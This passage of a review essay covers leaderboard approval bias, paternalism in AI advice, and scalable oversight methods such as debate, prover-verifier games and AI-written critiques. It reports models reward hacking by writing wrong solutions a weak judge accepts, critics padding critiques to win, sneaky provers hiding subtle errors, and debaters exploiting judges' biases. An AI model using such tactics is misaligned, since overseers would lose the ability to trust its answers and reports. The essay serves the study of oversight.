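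Tone may also affect approval. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), observes that recent models appear more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and adds emojis and positive or negative tone to the features the site adjusts for. Arena cautions that a positive tone may simply be more common in good answers.

Leaderboards also give developers an incentive to tune their models for votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated variant will be rated about 15 points too high on average. If the variants also differ in style, the company will tend to pick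 the one whose style wins the most votes.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data on what voters like. They concluded that developers had overfitted their models to the arena, improving the models' ratings more than their general quality.

Votes on such leaderboards reflect quality as well as style, so *Why machines will still not rule the world* goes too far when it suggests that the leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. In *RSI Arena*, models that made more progress on benchmarks also tended to get higher ratings from people, with a correlation of 0.73. The ratings did not follow results in competition mathematics, where the correlations were 0.10 and −0.30, but with only ten models these figures could be due to chance.

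### Who decides what benefits a user

If developers stop relying on what users like, somebody else has to decide what is good for those users. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to giving AI systems this role. Governments have defended nudging, which steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others, as a soft form of paternalism, but the essay argues that AI could turn it into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". A system that quietly guides millions of people would also interfere with the trial and error through which a society learns.

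A company might decide that its chatbot should discourage people from ending relationships, because many who do so in anger regret it. The chatbot would then discourage everyone, including people whose partners mistreat them. A friend with the same bias would affect only a few people, and other friends would disagree.

Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry. They think each person has to discover their own values, and write that an AI that substitutes its value judgements for the user's may disempower the user, "however well-intentioned" it is. But their study has an AI judge whether somebody's beliefs, values and actions are at risk, and calling an interaction "disempowering" can itself be paternalistic when the person knowingly asked for a decision.

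The researchers accept that people may have a robust wish to defer. Patients follow their doctors' advice, and most people who use satellite navigation don't miss navigating by the stars. The researchers count deferring as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's own values. Deferring is probably not harmful in this sense for the hungry user with the report.

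It is harder to say the same of another group in the study, who consulted Claude before almost every action and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Hundreds of such answers may leave someone less able to cope alone, even though each is harmless by itself, and a rating of one conversation would not show this.

The users who wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition" regretted following the advice. Their regret is a reason to think the advice was bad for them, and it does not depend on the values of the developer or anyone else. But regret, like a hindsight rating, misses errors that people never discover. People can also regret good advice. Someone with double vision who goes to hospital and waits all night to hear that nothing is wrong may wish they had stayed at home, even though going was right given the risk.

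Regret would be a better test if people knew the relevant facts when they judged the advice. A user who believes that colleagues are spying on them would have to learn what the colleagues were actually doing, which a chatbot company has no way to find out. When a person's preferences are less settled, as with the billionaire choosing a charity, the advice may also have shaped the values they later use to judge it.

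Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes rules that would leave more of the choice to the user. The AI would point out when a decision is unusually important, mention options the user has overlooked, and state disagreement openly. It would then usually help with whatever the user decided. It would decide whether to question how a user sees a problem by considering whether the user would thank it "either now or in hindsight".

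The author compared this ideal with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that the three systems often began a detailed analysis without asking whether the user was approaching the decision in the right way. The note took a couple of days, and the author calls its conclusions very tentative. The author also recognises that an AI that keeps questioning people's decisions would be annoying, and so would reserve such questioning mainly for high-stakes decisions.

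This approach answers the charge of paternalism best when the user lacks a fact. Telling the man with double vision that his symptoms could mean a stroke would have left the decision with him and made it a better one. The approach works less well when the user rejects the fact, as someone convinced of a conspiracy would, because that person might never thank the AI. Sharma and colleagues also make an exception for people in acute crisis, for whom immediate safety should come before autonomy.

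### Written rules and what companies measure

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, did not prevent the GPT-4o episode, and the company concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress rather than to stop a release.

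The table compares what OpenAI wrote after the episode with the disempowerment study's recommendations. OpenAI's entries describe its practice and promises. Most of the other entries are researchers' findings and proposals, which Anthropic has not necessarily adopted.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Sharma and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | User tests before a launch include usage patterns | Engagement may conflict with empowerment |
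| Short-term liking | Training gave it too much weight | It may reward disempowering replies |
| Long-term interest | Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight | Train on long-term outcomes and reward empowerment directly |
| Measurement | Test for sycophancy before launches | Rate real conversations for potential disempowerment |

Both identify the same weakness in immediate ratings, but one proposes measuring long-term satisfaction and the other empowerment. Long-term satisfaction is still approval, just measured later. Empowerment comes closer to benefit, but somebody has to define it, and the example of the hungry user shows how easily a definition can penalise a reply that many people would want.

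The evidence that engagement conflicts with empowerment is also thin. Sharma and colleagues found that, for most of the riskiest topics, potential disempowerment within a topic was higher in months when that topic made up a larger share of conversations. For mental health, the correlation was 0.92. But two quantities that both rise over a year will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other explanations.

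Anthropic also says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over many. One reply that gently agrees with a user's suspicion of a neighbour might pass any reasonable test, but thirty such replies could make the user certain. Anthropic therefore wants to study patterns across a user's conversations, which would require monitoring people more closely than many may like. It doubts that changing the model will be enough, because users often ask for these replies. It also recommends teaching people to recognise when they are handing over their judgement.

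## Tests of ways to help people judge answers

People who know they trust chatbots too readily still have to find the flaw in a particular answer. Researchers have tried to make this easier by adding a second AI to argue against the answer, by training models to write solutions that a weaker judge can check, and by having an AI list an answer's faults. These methods aim to improve how people judge an answer when they read it, whereas people give hindsight ratings after they see the outcome.

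### Why a lie might lose a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the winner earns a reward. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a wrong answer rests on an argument with 20 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check only one. Picking a step at random gives the judge a 5% chance of finding the error. If the opposing system knows where the error is, it can point the judge to that step.

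Debate works only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one, like a consumer hearing two finance professionals argue. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on early tests of debate, Bowman (2023) adds that the method fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He also worries that people may have blind spots that training can't remove.

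A member of Bowman's audience asked why a debater should have to defend something it doesn't believe, since scientific reviewers don't have to. Bowman answered that developers can't assume a model will pick the side it has the best evidence for. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

### Debates about hidden passages

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY, the set of reading questions from the experiment on convincing wrong answers. This time the judges could not see the passage at all. Two AI debaters could see it. Over three rounds, one argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The researchers assigned the adviser to argue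 for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who had the passage scored 89% on the hard questions from this set, so debate brought judges who didn't have the passage close to that level. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations.

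Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the passage, picked the most convincing. Debaters improved more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy rose. When a single adviser became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell. An adviser that persuaded the judge every time would bring accuracy down to 50%, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive arguments thus seem to help the judge only when an opponent argues the other side, at least on these questions. The evidence for this trend comes from AI judges, because people judged only the most persuasive debaters.

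The result also depends on a tool that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the passage. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The tool would have exposed the fabricated statistics about open-access journals in the earlier reading experiment. Another answer defended a false claim about the Belphins with genuine quotations, which the tool would have marked as verified, but an opponent could have quoted the lines that contradicted them.

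### Is a single adviser a fair comparison?

People who use a chatbot normally hear from one adviser and no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that deciding whether to accept a single model's answer has the structure of consultancy. But the advisers in these experiments were wrong half the time, more often than most chatbots are.

The benefit of adding an opponent could depend heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose judges who hear only the adviser are right 92% of the time when it argues for the truth and 64% of the time when it argues for a wrong answer. If the adviser is wrong half the time, judges are right 78% of the time, the figure that Khan and colleagues measured. If it is wrong 10% of the time, judges are right 89% of the time, about as often as the judges who saw a debate. An opponent may therefore add little on average for users of a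 mostly reliable chatbot, though it would still help when the chatbot is wrong.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with a single unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult questions than the assistant alone or people without help.

In the 2023 talk, Bowman described a study with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges eventually chose the right answer about 84% of the time, roughly ten points more than with one adviser, and the debates used 68% as many words. But even after months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

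### Debates without a hidden passage

A debater has less to add when the judge can already see everything relevant. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges did better with debate than with a randomly assigned adviser in mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. But when the debaters had no extra information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly, according to a literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026).

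Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with right and wrong general beliefs about the topic. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. These results do not firmly support the researchers' conclusion that debate improves accuracy and a single adviser does not. With debate, the number of correct answers from 92 people rose from 38 to 53, and 53 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference between the groups at the end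 could easily be due to chance.

Judges did better when they were very sure of their answers. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy. These figures are all well below the 88% for hidden passages. One likely reason is that these debates had no passage that a tool could use to verify quotations, so judges had to decide whom to believe about facts they couldn't check.

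A person's existing beliefs also affect how much a debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who had more mistaken beliefs to correct. Debaters can also exploit people's biases deliberately. In many of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to trigger a known bias. Among judges who explained their decisions in writing, 62% (121 of 196) sided with that debater, and no type of reasoning they described protected them.

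### When AI judges benefit

Results with AI judges vary by model. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why critics help judges only some of the time. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was free to agree, said whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising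 wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But the condition under which a critic helps is easy to test before anyone relies on a debate, and it resembles the one under which explanations improve decisions.

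Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI advisers tried to resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge. It did about 3% to 4% worse than debate with the two stronger judges, probably because they could get more information from opposing arguments.

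### Training a model against an opponent

Debate was originally meant to provide a better training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model wrote a solution, a second copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. If the judge voted for the solution in six of eight attempts, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

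Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. For tasks without an answer key, the stability probably matters more than the two-point gain over training without a critic, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

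The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also removed some useful detail. They think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. No people judged these debates, so the experiment can't show whether long critiques would sway a human judge as easily.

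### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

Another approach changes the answer itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. They made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

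To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The large one, the prover, writes solutions and receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. The small one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

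1. The verifier learns from solutions whose correctness is known to score right ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. In the helpful role it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are right, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions that are wrong.

The sneaky solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. Let V′ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score for that problem. The prover's reward is

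- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

A wrong solution that scores 2 points above average therefore earns the sneaky prover 2 and costs the helpful prover 2.

OpenAI illustrates the sneaky prover's progress with a simple problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 9 × 5 is 36, which is easy to spot. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest correctly, so only a reader who went back to the question would notice.

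After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from before training, and the solutions were right more often. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". A verifier that was too small made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

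One way to avoid the tax is to separate solving from explaining. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to find the right answer and a second, a "translator", to turn the first model's solution into a form that is easy to check. The translation need not show how the first model reached its answer, but that may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

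### Checkable answers and answers that seem clear

An answer can seem clear without being checkable. Kirchner and colleagues define checkability as the verifier accepting the helpful prover's solutions, which are correct, and rejecting every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could write. Nobody can test every possible wrong solution, so they measured how hard it was to train a prover whose wrong solutions the verifier accepted.

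A developer who collects only clarity ratings can't tell whether readers can check the solutions. Suppose readers give right and wrong solutions the same clarity rating, 4.5 out of 5. If they accept 90% of the right solutions and 85% of the wrong ones, the solutions seem clear but are not checkable. The solutions would be checkable if readers still accepted 90% of the right ones but only 10% of the wrong ones.

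Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was right. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that they retrained the verifier on known answers after every round. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This human test was a pilot with design flaws, as was the test in which people had more trouble with later sneaky solutions. The result therefore doesn't prove that rewarding convincingness fails, but it provides no evidence that doing so makes answers easier for people to check.

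The main result comes from only one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. The researchers trained against a small model and were surprised that the benefit carried over to people. The benefit might not carry over to medical advice, where a reader may understand every sentence and still not know whether the advice leaves out an important symptom.

### AI-written critiques

A critique tells the reader where an answer may be wrong without changing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in computer programs. Experienced contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and these ratings supplied the reward for RLHF. The training still relied on the contractors' approval, but they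 knew about at least one real bug in each program, so they were less likely to approve of a critique that missed it.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors.

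It also raised far more false alarms than people did, including bugs that did not exist and trivial complaints. The number of real and false problems tended to rise together, because a longer list is more likely to contain both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating 28 versions of a critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + m × number of passages criticised,

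where a larger m favours longer critiques. They don't know which balance would be best for training.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people who worked alone. These teams found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones. The people mainly deleted bad comments and less often added new ones.

Removing false alarms can be useful when most answers are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports 16 of these bugs along with 20 imaginary ones in the sound programs. Only 16 of its 36 reports (44%) are real. If a reviewer rejects 15 of the false reports and mistakenly rejects 2 of the real ones, 14 of the remaining 19 reports (74%) are real. A reviewer who can't tell real reports from false ones adds nothing, and may mark good programs as faulty.

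McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Second raters who reviewed an answer with a critique reporting a problem lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters who had no critiques. This suggests that the first raters had missed many errors. But the two groups are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false alarm. The study did not test whether training on the corrected ratings produces a better assistant.

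### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Known right answers | Honest assistant | Tested with people on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Training can work without them | Not assumed, but somebody must argue well for the truth | Stories, science, claims about COVID-19 |
| Prover-verifier training | Required for the training problems | Not assumed, because training includes a dishonest prover | School mathematics |
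| AI-written critiques | Inserted bugs served this purpose in most of the training data | Required where the reader can't check the critic's claims | Programs and other ChatGPT answers |

The entries on honesty describe the designs more than the evidence. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had already been trained with RLHF, which made them tend to be honest, and that debate may not work with models that try to deceive.

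These experiments all scored judgements against a known answer, a known bug or another rater's opinion, so none tested whether people did better by their own standards. Armstrong's exam would likewise reward correct beliefs. Hindsight ratings come closer to measuring personal benefit, although the shoppers who gave them were pursuing goals the researchers had set.

Some personal decisions depend on a fact that an opposing debater or a critic could supply. Either could have mentioned stroke to the man with double vision. A debate about a quarrel is harder to judge, because both debaters would have only the user's account, and the user would be judging a quarrel they were part of. The billionaire's choice of charity would have no right answer that could be used to train the debaters or score his decision.
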